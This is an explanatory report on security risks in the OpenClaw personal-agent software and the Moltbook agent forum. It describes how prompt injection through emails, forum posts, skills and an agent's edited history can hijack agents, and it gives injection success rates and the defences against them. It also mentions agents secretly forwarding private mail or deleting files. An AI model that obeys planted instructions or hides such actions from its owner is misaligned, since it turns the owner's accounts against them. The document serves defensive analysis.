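# Security and social risks of autonomous AI agents already in use

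## What agent platforms are and how their risks are described

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out steps with tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one question at a time, an agent can read a mailbox, delete messages, fill in a form and write to other people, all without supervision. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and gives it its accounts and permissions. A third party is anyone the agent affects who neither runs it nor agreed to deal with it.

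An agent platform is software or a website on which many agents run or meet. Two platforms, OpenClaw and Moltbook, made personal agents widely known in early 2026. OpenClaw is free software that people install on their own computers, and Moltbook is a forum where agents, mostly from OpenClaw, post to one another. Since then, some observers have seen the danger as a computer-security problem with familiar causes, and others as an early sign of machines slipping out of human control.

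### How a personal agent handles a request

OpenClaw connects to an external language model that its owner chooses, such as Anthropic's Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models or the Chinese model DeepSeek. The owner talks to OpenClaw through WhatsApp, Telegram or another messaging app. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the abilities of such agents into planning, memory and tool use. It divides OpenClaw itself into five parts: a gateway that connects the messaging apps, a runtime that calls the model, a set of tools, add-ons known as skills, and stored sessions. Even a simple request such as "sort my inbox" can involve all five.

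Suppose the owner types those words into Telegram. The gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine, receives the message and attaches it to the right conversation. Under the default settings described in OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and on most channels a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer. Documented exceptions include container images (packaged copies of the software), which listen for outside connections by default, and a few workplace chat channels, where every member of the workspace is trusted.

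OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the steps of a run in order: intake, context assembly, model, tools, reply and saving. The model retains nothing between runs, so during context assembly the runtime combines OpenClaw's basic instructions, the installed skills, notes about the owner, the conversation so far and the new message into one long text and sends it to the model. A skill is an add-on, made up of instructions and sometimes code, that tells an agent how to do a task, such as using a particular mail program. Users share thousands of skills.

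The model usually responds to "sort my inbox" with a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to list the newest messages. OpenClaw checks that the request has the right form, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then uses the longer text to generate the next request, such as one to open or file a message. In practice, planning consists of repeating this loop, with each result shaping the next request, until the model produces a reply for the owner.

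Once the agent retrieves its first email, a stranger's words sit in the same text as the owner's instruction. So do the words of any web page, document or attachment the agent opens. Locking strangers out of the chat does not prevent this, as the developers acknowledge in OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*: "The content itself is a threat surface, not just the sender." OpenClaw puts boundary markers around such material to label it as untrusted, but the label is also just text and does not force the model to treat the material as untrusted.

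Agents work close to secrets, many of which are API keys, strings that let whoever holds them act as a given account. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, a single folder on the owner's computer can hold WhatsApp credentials, access tokens for other services, the login for the model provider, and transcripts containing private messages and pasted passwords. Any program or user with access to those files can read the transcripts. According to OpenClaw's guidance on credentials, an agent with file tools can also open a plain-text key stored where it has access. The agent's commands run directly on the owner's machine unless the owner switches on a sandbox, an enclosed area cut off from the rest of the machine. The owner's inbox also holds secrets, since many online services send password resets there.

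When the sorting ends, the agent reports back in Telegram and OpenClaw saves the exchange. For longer-term memory, OpenClaw keeps plain text files: one for lasting facts and decisions, an optional one for the owner's preferences, and dated notes for each day. It loads the first two at the start of a session. "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk," the developers write. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw runs a silent turn reminding the model to save anything important, then condenses the conversation into a summary. An instruction such as "ask me before you delete anything" therefore lasts only if it is kept in the summary or a file. Even then, the saved text only reminds the model of the instruction and doesn't enforce it. For hard limits, the developers point owners to approval settings and sandboxing.

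Jin and colleagues point out that planted text and sensitive details can remain in an agent's stored memory after the exchange that introduced them and influence later exchanges. OpenClaw's background routine for moving notes into long-term memory now screens out material from untrusted sources.

OpenClaw also runs without being prompted. First-time setup creates a scheduled job called "Proactive check", which, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, runs every 30 minutes by default when the agent is idle and can end silently if there is nothing to report. Earlier versions called this the heartbeat and ran it every half-hour, or hourly with some Anthropic logins. In their announcement of version 2.0, OpenClaw's developers suggested an agent that watches the inbox for mail from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when homework is due. Such an agent monitors the inbox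 as an ongoing task, and what it does next depends on an email someone else wrote, without the owner present.

### Prompt injection and the "lethal trifecta"

Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Both attacks work because software joins trusted instructions and untrusted input into a single string. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Because the same input can produce different results, the model may follow a planted instruction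 on one run and ignore it on another.

Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into producing output that its maker forbids. A jailbreak embarrasses the vendor, while prompt injection lets an outsider use the user's own accounts against them. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem.

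His best-known argument is that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to text the attacker could have written, and some way to send data out. The attacker plants text requesting the data, and the agent fetches it and sends it out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft. Loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click can also send data out. A single email tool can supply all three abilities, because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the tool sends mail.

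Willison has collected dozens of demonstrations of such theft, from April 2023 onwards, against products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. People who assemble an agent from parts have no vendor to do that for them, and OpenClaw owners are in roughly that position. OpenClaw meets all three conditions, as Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* pointed out early in 2026, and its default settings let an agent with the messaging tool write to conversations and apps other than the one a request came from. In a harmless example from the version 2.0 announcement, a man's brother texts to ask which iPad the man bought for their father, and the agent searches the man's email for the receipt and answers the brother. To do this, the agent needs access to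 private data, a message from an outsider and a way to send information out.

It is less clear than it was in 2025 how far better models and safeguards weaken the argument. OpenClaw's developers now consider a recent, capable model a real protection, but concede that attackers who adapt still get through. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which uses fixed rules to limit outgoing network requests, much like Willison's own remedy. In August Anthropic published a test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models running with an automatic check on their actions. Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that he would "love to believe" the problem is solved, but he doubts that any such check could catch harmful software that an agent installs as a routine part of a job. He also considers a defence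 that stops 99 per cent of attacks a failure, because an attacker will look for the rest. The Anthropic result is strong evidence about Claude Code, but much weaker evidence about a home-made setup that combines OpenClaw with an older or smaller model and skills written by strangers.

Blocking outgoing channels also does not prevent other kinds of harm. Besides theft, Jin and colleagues list two aims an attacker may have, diverting the agent to a different task and making it destroy something. Deleting files requires no outgoing channel, and an agent can also delete the wrong files by mistake, without an attacker. Owners can require the agent to ask before risky steps, but people approve many requests out of habit. In an Anthropic study that Willison discusses, 1,053 paid developers each met one plainly dangerous command among the usual permission requests, and only 13.6 per cent refused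 it. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 89 per cent for its automatic check.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook since November 2025

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 as Warelay, a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Willison, in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, traced the later names through the project's change history: CLAWDIS from 3 December, Clawdbot from early January 2026, Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January. Trademark complaints from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, forced the change to Moltbot, and Steinberger dropped that name after three days because he found it awkward to say. By 19 December, when the software was still called CLAWDIS, its one-line description had become "Personal AI Assistant".

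Interest in OpenClaw grew quickly. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, reported that it had more than 114,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and by 2 March it had 247,000. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. Willison also picked OpenClaw as the software most likely to end in a "Challenger disaster", a reference to the space shuttle lost in 1986.

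On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after the project. A week later Willison noted that "Claw" was becoming a general term for agents that run on personal hardware, take instructions through messaging apps and can schedule their own tasks.

Version 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026, with work from 933 contributors and a simpler installation that can use a ChatGPT or Claude subscription already set up on the computer. In January, one of the project's maintainers had warned that anyone who could not run a command line should stay away from it. The new installer makes setup easier for such people, but the owner still has to know about the sandbox and turn it on.

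Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026, during the three days when OpenClaw was called Moltbot. Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, had an AI assistant write the code for the site, a forum where agents post, comment and vote while humans may only read. Owners link themselves to their agents with a post on X, and the agents then check the forum about every half-hour. In Willison's terms, this steadily supplies text from strangers to agents that may also have access to their owners' email. Within days of the launch, security researchers found that outsiders could access the site's database.

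Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. The forum is still running, and on 6 June 2026 it listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 (about 7 per cent) counted as human-verified.

### Two descriptions of the risk

Since Moltbook's first days, people have described agents both as science fiction coming true and as a security risk. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, called the site "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Takeoff is the point at which AI starts to improve too fast for people to keep up. Platformer reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake, and its own list of ways to think about the site began with "security nightmare".

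Near-term risk is harm that agents in use today cause or make possible, whether through attackers, operators or the agents' own errors. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

The same event can be described as a near-term harm or as a loss of control. Suppose an agent obeys a line planted in an email and forwards its owner's correspondence to a stranger. Treating this as a near-term harm means asking who wrote the email, who gave the agent access to the mailbox and who left it a way to send things out, and the remedies are permissions and filters. Someone who calls it loss of control will stress that a machine acted against its owner's wishes. Whether that description is accurate depends on whether the owner could switch the agent off and change the passwords, which a security account may barely mention.

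## The exposed Moltbook database

Three days after Moltbook opened, outsiders found that anyone could take over any account on the site because its database was missing a setting. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours. Such mistakes are common on new websites, but Moltbook's accounts belonged to agents, many of which could also reach their owners' email and files.

### A public key without access rules

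Schlicht built Moltbook by "vibe coding", which means he described what he wanted and left the code to an AI assistant. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, which examined the site, quotes his post on X saying he "just had a vision for the technical architecture".

The assistant built Moltbook on Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites. The site sends each visitor's browser a key, which the browser uses to fetch posts from the database. Anyone who inspects the page's code can read this key, and Supabase designed it to be public. The key identifies which customer's database a request is for.

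Supabase protects data with a separate set of access rules, known as row-level security. These might let any visitor read posts, let an account change only its own posts, and let no visitor read stored credentials. Supabase checks each request against the rules, so a stranger with the public key gets only the access the site's developer intended. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key, which every visitor's browser received, could read and change the data as an administrator could.

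Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak told Reuters that the flaw was a classic byproduct of vibe coding (Carrier Management, 2026). Gal Nagli, who wrote up Wiz's findings, said in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) that the company had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. This fits a simple explanation, that a founder who leaves all the code to an assistant is less likely to notice a missing access rule. It doesn't establish that AI assistants forget these rules more often than human programmers do.

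### Discovery and repair

Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australia-based security specialist, found the open database independently of Wiz. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* published his finding on 31 January 2026. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reported that 404 Media had confirmed the exposure itself and demonstrated it with O'Reilly's permission. O'Reilly had also contacted Schlicht, who replied that he would have AI try to fix the problem. O'Reilly said in Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* that Schlicht later stopped answering.

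Wiz's researchers found the key within minutes of browsing the site as ordinary visitors. They first wrote to Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and sent the details 18 minutes later. Moltbook closed the tables that held the agents' credentials and the owners' details at 23:29, and those with private messages, votes and follows at 00:13 on 1 February. Wiz then discovered that strangers could still change posts, which Moltbook blocked at 00:44. Wiz found more open tables at 00:50, and Moltbook had closed the last of them by 01:00.

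Each round of repairs dealt with the openings known at the time, so for an hour and a quarter after the first repair, strangers could no longer read the agents' credentials but could still rewrite their posts. Nagli had proved this by replacing the text of a live post with a notice that he was testing the site. Once a repair blocked editing, he could not change the post back, and Moltbook's team deleted it a few hours later.

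### What outsiders could read

Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records. The most sensitive were the API keys that some 1.5 million registered agents used to identify themselves to Moltbook. Anyone who copied a key could post and send messages as that agent. The database also held the codes that owners use to claim their agents. O'Reilly pointed out that an attacker could have used these codes to take over any of about 1.47 million unclaimed accounts before the owner finished setting it up.

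Most of the roughly 35,000 exposed email addresses belonged to people who had signed up for early access to a planned product for developers, not to owners of agents. Wiz found 29,631 addresses in the sign-up list, and Reuters reported that the addresses of more than 6,000 owners leaked.

Outsiders could also read 4,060 private conversations between agents, which Moltbook stored unencrypted. Some contained credentials for unrelated services, including OpenAI API keys in plain text, so the flaw exposed accounts outside Moltbook too. A secure database would not have fully protected these keys, because an agent that sends its owner's key to another agent has already given it to a stranger.

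### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, a ratio of 88 agents per person. Wiz concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". News reports widely repeated the ratio.

The average is a poor estimate of how many accounts a typical owner registered. Moltbook set no limit on how quickly one program could register accounts. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Nagli told the Associated Press he had directed his own agent to register a million. If that million was part of the 1.5 million, one security researcher accounted for two-thirds of the advertised total, and the average without his accounts is about 29 per owner.

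O'Reilly found that owners had verified just over 16,000 accounts with the required post on X, which is close to Wiz's figure of 17,000 owners. The most likely explanation is that most of these owners had claimed one agent each and that nearly all the other accounts had no confirmed owner. Some people surely ran many agents, but we can't work out how many people did so from the ratio of accounts to owners.

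The number of registered agents is also a poor measure of activity. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 agents that had posted or commented by 29 March. A screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) shows that Moltbook's homepage had by then listed more than 2.8 million registered agents, so only about 6 per cent had posted or commented.

The ratio is therefore good evidence that Moltbook's headline number was inflated, but weak evidence about autonomy, meaning how far the agents chose their own words and actions. An owner can dictate every post by a single agent but would struggle to do so for 88, and can instead leave them all running unattended. Estimating how many posts humans shaped requires evidence about the posts themselves, such as their timing.

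Wiz also found that Moltbook had no way to check whether an account belonged to an AI, and that a person could publish a post in an agent's name with an ordinary web request. "There was no verification of identity," Luttwak told Reuters. The owner's post on X showed only that some human had claimed the account. Gizmodo reported that one programmer had already published a tool for people who wanted to post without an agent.

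### Why editing was worse than reading

A stolen token stops working once the site replaces it. The power to edit posts also put everyone who read them at risk. A forged post on an ordinary forum may mislead people, but reading it can't make them hand over their passwords. Moltbook's readers included OpenClaw agents that could act on what they read, as Roytburg (2026) stressed in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, so a forged post could carry a prompt injection.

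*Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026) gives the example of ClawdbotMaurice, an agent that introduced itself on Moltbook as being connected to its owner's calendar and smart-home controls. If that was true, a planted instruction might have led it to switch off the lights and turn up the heating.

Anyone with an account could already post such a line without the database flaw. But editing let an attacker insert it into popular posts or those by well-known accounts, and do so across the whole site at once. O'Reilly was most worried about the agents' own past posts. With an agent's credentials, he told Gizmodo, attackers could "plant malicious instructions in an agent's own history", and the agent might trust the text as something it had written itself.

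O'Reilly was describing a possible attack. Roytburg wrote that potentially millions of agents could have picked up planted instructions, but the number would probably have been smaller. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found only 55,932 agents that posted or commented over fourteen days around the site's launch. Others may have read without writing, but many agents that read a planted instruction would have ignored it. Tens of thousands of agents with access to private accounts would still be a large target.

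Moltbook can also influence its agents more directly than any post can. Agents join by reading a set of instructions on the site, which Willison described when it opened. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that on each half-hourly visit, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist to tell agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 per cent. Wiz reported changing a post in the database but did not report any access to the checklist. Still, the fall in posting shows how much someone who took over that file could do, and the people who run Moltbook can change it whenever they like.

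Kirk, who works for the identity-management company Okta, considers the database flaw minor compared with the access that owners give their agents. Okta sells tools for limiting such access, so this emphasis suits its business. But he is right that the repairs of 1 February did not remove the larger danger, because the agents kept reading strangers' posts and had the same access to their owners' accounts.

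### Whether anyone exploited the leak

No public report has identified anyone who used the open database to do harm. Wiz said it had deleted all the data it accessed. O'Reilly and Wiz found the flaw separately within days of the launch, and Wiz needed only minutes, so other people may have found it too without reporting it. Neither Schlicht nor Moltbook answered the questions that Reuters, the Associated Press and Fortune sent them in the first week of February.

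Wiz warned that the exposure raised questions about the integrity of every post, vote and reputation score from the period. An edited post would have looked like any other to the people taking screenshots. The name above a Moltbook post from the days before 1 February is therefore weak evidence of who wrote it, even if the account belonged to an agent.

According to Li, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and had reset all the tokens when it returned on 3 February, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. O'Reilly told Gizmodo he assumed that Moltbook had not replaced the tokens, because new ones would lock out every agent and the site had no obvious way to send them to the owners, but he probably spoke before the restart. The reset made any copied Moltbook tokens useless but did not affect the OpenAI keys in the private messages, which their owners had to cancel at OpenAI.

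### A test meant to admit only AIs

Later in February, Moltbook introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out humans rather than the automated programs that an ordinary CAPTCHA blocks. When an account submits a post or comment, the site can respond with an arithmetic problem written in words and broken up with stray symbols. The account has five minutes to answer, and ten failures lead to suspension, according to the agent instructions reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026).

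The puzzle relies on language models reading garbled text much faster than people can. Critics soon objected that a person could have an AI solve it. A patient person could also solve it unaided within the five-minute limit, because it involves only two numbers and one operation.

In *aCAPTCHA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why such tests are hard to design. A password or token shows which account is making a request, but a human, a simple script and an AI agent can all hold the same one. The researchers reviewed five reverse CAPTCHAs by independent developers and found that short scripts could solve the challenges without real reasoning. A script that passed each question to a language model would get through all of them. Moltbook's puzzle was not among the five and demands more reading than most of them, but it has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues propose a chain of linked tasks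 with a time limit too short for any human. Even a perfect version would prove only that a capable agent had answered, and the agent's owner could still have dictated the post.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after 25 February, when the puzzle appeared in Moltbook's instructions to agents. The share of posts marked as verified fell from 60.3 to 27.6 per cent, while the share still pending rose from 28.7 to 66.8 per cent. The share flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 per cent, and the number of posts per day more than doubled.

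The puzzle may not have caused the increase, because the same update relaxed Moltbook's rules on which accounts agents should follow. Pending posts are not supposed to be publicly visible, so the puzzle may have kept some of the extra spam away from readers. The puzzle did not show who was writing the posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, whose data extend to a month after the change, could not determine whether any given account was autonomous, directed by a human or operated by one.

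## OpenClaw: exposed installations, malicious add-ons and hidden instructions

Moltbook ran on one database, and its developers closed the hole within hours, but OpenClaw runs on tens of thousands of separate computers, and a fix reaches each one only when its owner installs an update or changes a setting. An attacker can reach an agent through a control panel left open to the internet, a harmful skill the owner installs, or instructions hidden in something the agent reads. Open panels and harmful skills are old problems, and security teams already know partial remedies for them. Hidden instructions exploit the way language models read text, so updates can reduce the danger but have not removed it.

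### Control panels open to the internet

OpenClaw's gateway is the program that passes incoming messages to the agent. It also serves a control panel, a web page from which the owner runs the agent. An outsider who takes over the gateway can use any account the agent can reach. In early February 2026 SecurityScorecard, a company that rates other organisations' security, scanned the internet for these panels and had counted more than 40,000 after 24 hours (*How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*).

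SiliconANGLE (2026) described the method as live reconnaissance of the whole internet. Such a scan sends requests to public addresses and records which ones respond as an OpenClaw panel. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported early results of 40,214 installations at 28,663 addresses, since several installations can share an address. The addresses were in 76 countries.

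A panel that answers a scan may still require a password and run current software, so it isn't necessarily vulnerable. SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 installations, or 32 per cent, as open to remote code execution, which means that an outsider could run commands on the machine. As the count kept rising, HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reported 15,200 such installations and 42,900 addresses, a ratio of 35.4 per cent, which matches the share in SecurityScorecard's own account.

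Infosecurity Magazine also reported that 63 per cent of installations were vulnerable. That larger share presumably includes weaknesses that wouldn't allow a full takeover. About a third is a safer estimate for installations that a stranger could have taken over, and even that is probably somewhat high. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reported that the agents were running vulnerable versions of the software. An old version number shows that a known flaw applies, but other protections on the machine might still stop an attack.

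The University of Hong Kong had warned about a smaller but more vulnerable group of installations when the software was still called Clawdbot. The university's *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable* reported more than 900 gateways with no login, which a visitor could enter without exploiting a software flaw.

Scans for a security flaw usually find fewer affected machines as owners install the fix. Jeremy Turner, who leads threat research at SecurityScorecard, said OpenClaw's count was "doing the opposite" because so many people were adopting it.

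There is less evidence that anyone exploited the panels. SecurityScorecard matched 549 installations with earlier breach activity, and Infosecurity Magazine took this to mean that attacks were already under way. The match doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw, and the breaches may have happened before anyone installed it. Turner predicted that criminals would turn the exposed machines into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, or use them to mine cryptocurrency.

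The gateway normally accepts only local connections. Most of the open panels probably belonged to people who had changed that setting, perhaps to reach the agent from a phone, or who ran OpenClaw in a container, where the gateway accepts outside connections by default.

Mistakes in the code made the exposure worse. One early flaw, which the developers fixed in version 2026.1.29, let a malicious web page obtain the token that opens the gateway. The attack worked even if the gateway accepted only local connections, because the owner's browser made the connection. Tenable's *From Clawdbot to Moltbot to OpenClaw* also warned of ways to bypass the login. The advisories collected by GitLab include a leak of the token for a Telegram bot, which would let an attacker impersonate the bot, and a macOS flaw that could turn login data into a command. Another bug, which involved no attacker, could make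 OpenClaw's clean-up routine shut down other people's programs on a shared computer because their names matched a pattern. Programmers have made errors like these for decades, and none of them depends on the language model's output.

Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the version 2.0 installer now stops any network installation that would put OpenClaw online without authentication. The developers also provide a command that owners can run to check for risky settings. Neither measure helps someone who installed the software in January and hasn't looked at it since.

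Another problem for companies is that employees and suppliers install OpenClaw without asking. Turner compared this to hiring somebody and giving them all the data on the computer where the software runs. SecurityScorecard recommends keeping agents on a separate part of the network and giving each as few permissions as possible. It sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm, but its scan results fit its central claim that the immediate risk came from access rather than autonomy.

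### Malicious skills on ClawHub

An owner who has closed off the control panel can still install a harmful skill from ClawHub, the public site where OpenClaw users share skills. A skill can do harm without containing any code, because the agent may follow its written instructions to download a program from elsewhere or copy a file of passwords, using permissions that the owner granted for other work. Jin and colleagues list the developer who publishes such a skill among the likely attackers, along with strangers in chats and people who control a document or web page that the agent reads.

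Users have little information for judging whether a skill is safe. A tutorial by Datawhale, a Chinese AI-learning community, suggests checking whether the author is well known, how many people have installed the skill, how they rate it, and whether it asks for more permissions than it needs. Permissions are better evidence of safety than popularity, since a publisher can automate downloads, but the user has to understand them. The tutorial also recommends a skill that scans other skills, but users download it from the same site and have to trust it too.

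Researchers at Cisco tested a third-party skill in January and found that it sent data out and used prompt injection without the user's knowledge. They concluded that the site did too little vetting. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks harmful software packages, then reported that attackers had uploaded 14 malicious skills disguised as cryptocurrency tools in the last days of the month. In early February the security company Koi checked the 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 of them (12 per cent) malicious. Nearly all 341 belonged to a single campaign.

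Part of the jump from 14 to 341 came from a more thorough search. The 12 per cent is a share of listings, which a campaign can easily raise by uploading hundreds of near-identical skills. It doesn't measure how many owners installed a malicious skill, which matters more for the harm done. Still, a newcomer who searched for skills on a popular topic such as cryptocurrency had a serious chance of finding a malicious one.

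In February OpenClaw's developers arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs, to scan the skills on ClawHub. Antivirus programs are good at recognising code that has done harm elsewhere, but they are likely to do worse with a new skill containing instructions in ordinary English to send a file to an unfamiliar address.

The release notes for OpenClaw 2.0, *v2026.8.1*, describe further checks on plugins, which are add-ons that extend the software itself. Before installing a plugin, OpenClaw now rechecks that the publisher, version and files match what was approved. This protects against a swap after approval but not against a plugin that was harmful from the start. The release also stops non-owners from reaching owner-only tools through a skill's commands, which limits the damage when several people share an agent.

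### How often hidden instructions work

An attacker who can't open the panel or get a skill installed can still plant instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or, as on Moltbook, another agent's post. Jin and colleagues add that the instructions may be encoded, and that on a shared installation their effects can spread from one user to another.

The developers of OpenClaw cite hijacking success rates from a 2026 public contest, in which participants made 272,000 attempts against agents in 41 scenarios. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's larger models resisted better than its smaller ones.

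This scoring method keeps the attack success rates low. If an agent forwarded private mail to a stranger and then mentioned it in its report, the rules counted the attack as a failure, even though the stranger had received the mail. The contest also tested models in its own scenarios rather than in installed copies of OpenClaw, where the result depends on the owner's tools and settings too. The four models for which OpenClaw's developers quote rates date from 2025, so the contest is better evidence that the choice of model matters than of how well current models resist attack.

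Attackers can try repeatedly, so even a low success rate per attempt can give them a high chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For Claude Opus 4.5, p is 0.005, so the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. For an attacker who sends one such email a day for a year, it is about 84 per cent.

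| Model | Success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Attempts needed for a better-than-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 39% | 139 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 63% | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 73% | 53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | over 99.9% | 8 |

Real attempts aren't independent. A planted instruction that fails once will often fail again on the same model, so an attacker who just resends one email will do worse than the table suggests. An attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the text can do much better. OpenClaw's developers cite published success rates above 80 per cent against the best defences once attackers adapt. Those results may differ less from the contest's 0.5 per cent than they appear to, because even without any learning, 322 independent attempts at 0.5 per cent each would give an attacker an 80 per cent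 chance of at least one success.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's August test of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, 100 attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one success. The real rate may well be far lower, but showing that would take many more attempts.

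Attackers can also send the same email to many agents. If it has a 0.5 per cent chance of hijacking any one agent, it would be expected to hijack 50 out of 10,000. For a single owner with a recent model and no particular enemies, any one message poses little risk. Most of the danger comes from letting the agent read strangers' messages for months with full access to the owner's accounts.

Before the model reads outside text, OpenClaw labels it as untrusted and removes character strings that some self-hosted models interpret as the start of a new speaker's turn. Without this removal, an email could contain a forged message that seemed to come from the system. The developers say the filter closes "one specific tokenizer-layer bypass". It does not block persuasive requests in plain English.

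### Defences and what they cost

OpenClaw's developers recommend protecting anything an owner couldn't bear to lose with limits that the software enforces regardless of the model's output. Most of these limits make the agent less useful, and several are off by default.

| Defence | What it costs | Default in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening who may message the agent | New contacts have to pair first | On for most chat channels |
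| Approval before commands | Interruptions, and unattended jobs that stall | Off for commands outside a sandbox |
| Isolation in a sandbox | No network access at first, and more setup for skills | Off |
| Separate agent for reading outside text | More setup, and a summary in place of the original | Off |
| Checks on add-ons | Fewer skills to choose from, and time spent reading them | Partly on |

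OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes five ways to handle commands on the owner's machine: block them all, run only those on a list, ask a person about any not on the list, let an automatic reviewer judge those cases, or run everything without the ordinary prompts. Outside a sandbox, the default is to run everything, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, where the developers call running commands without approval "YOLO mode". An owner can still take the command tool away from the agent.

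Asking a person to approve commands is safer only if the person reads the request, and most of the developers in Anthropic's study let even a plainly dangerous command through. Human approval also works poorly for an agent that runs overnight, because OpenClaw by default refuses a command when nobody answers the prompt. As a compromise, the automatic reviewer can permit a single command of low or medium risk, refuse it with a reason, or refer the decision to a person. After three refusals in a row, it must involve a person.

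Since version 2.0, approvals apply to the exact command the owner saw, and OpenClaw checks that a script hasn't changed before running it. The owner can also review and revoke standing permissions for recurring jobs. An approved command can still alter any file the agent can reach, and the software that runs the script may not behave as the owner expected. The developers say that approvals are meant to protect against accidents and that approvals don't make files read-only.

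According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, tools in the sandbox by default have neither network access nor the owner's working files. This isolation would stop many thefts, but it also makes software installations fail, and a skill that needs an API key or another programming language requires extra setup. The gateway and any tools the owner exempts stay outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's developers call the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary" but say it limits the damage when the model does something foolish.

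Datawhale strongly recommends a partial sandbox setting to everyone, especially beginners. This setting sandboxes group chats and other secondary conversations but runs the owner's main conversation directly on the computer. If the owner types "sort my inbox" in the main conversation, the agent reads strangers' emails without any protection from the sandbox. Sandboxing every conversation would be better for that owner, although more things wouldn't work.

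A stricter alternative is to run OpenClaw inside another company's isolation software. NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) describes NemoClaw, which intercepts connections to any site that isn't on an approved list and asks the operator whether to allow them. The default list includes Telegram, GitHub and ClawHub. Many agents would be of little use without these sites, but Telegram and GitHub also accept messages and files, so a hijacked agent might send data out through either one.

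OpenClaw's developers suggest having a separate agent with few or no tools read untrusted material and pass a summary to the main agent. An instruction planted in the material then reaches an agent that can do little with it. However, the summary may leave out something the owner needed or pass on part of the planted instruction. The setup also requires care, because OpenClaw's Gmail connection gives each incoming message its own conversation but leaves the agent's tools available, and agents can message one another by default.

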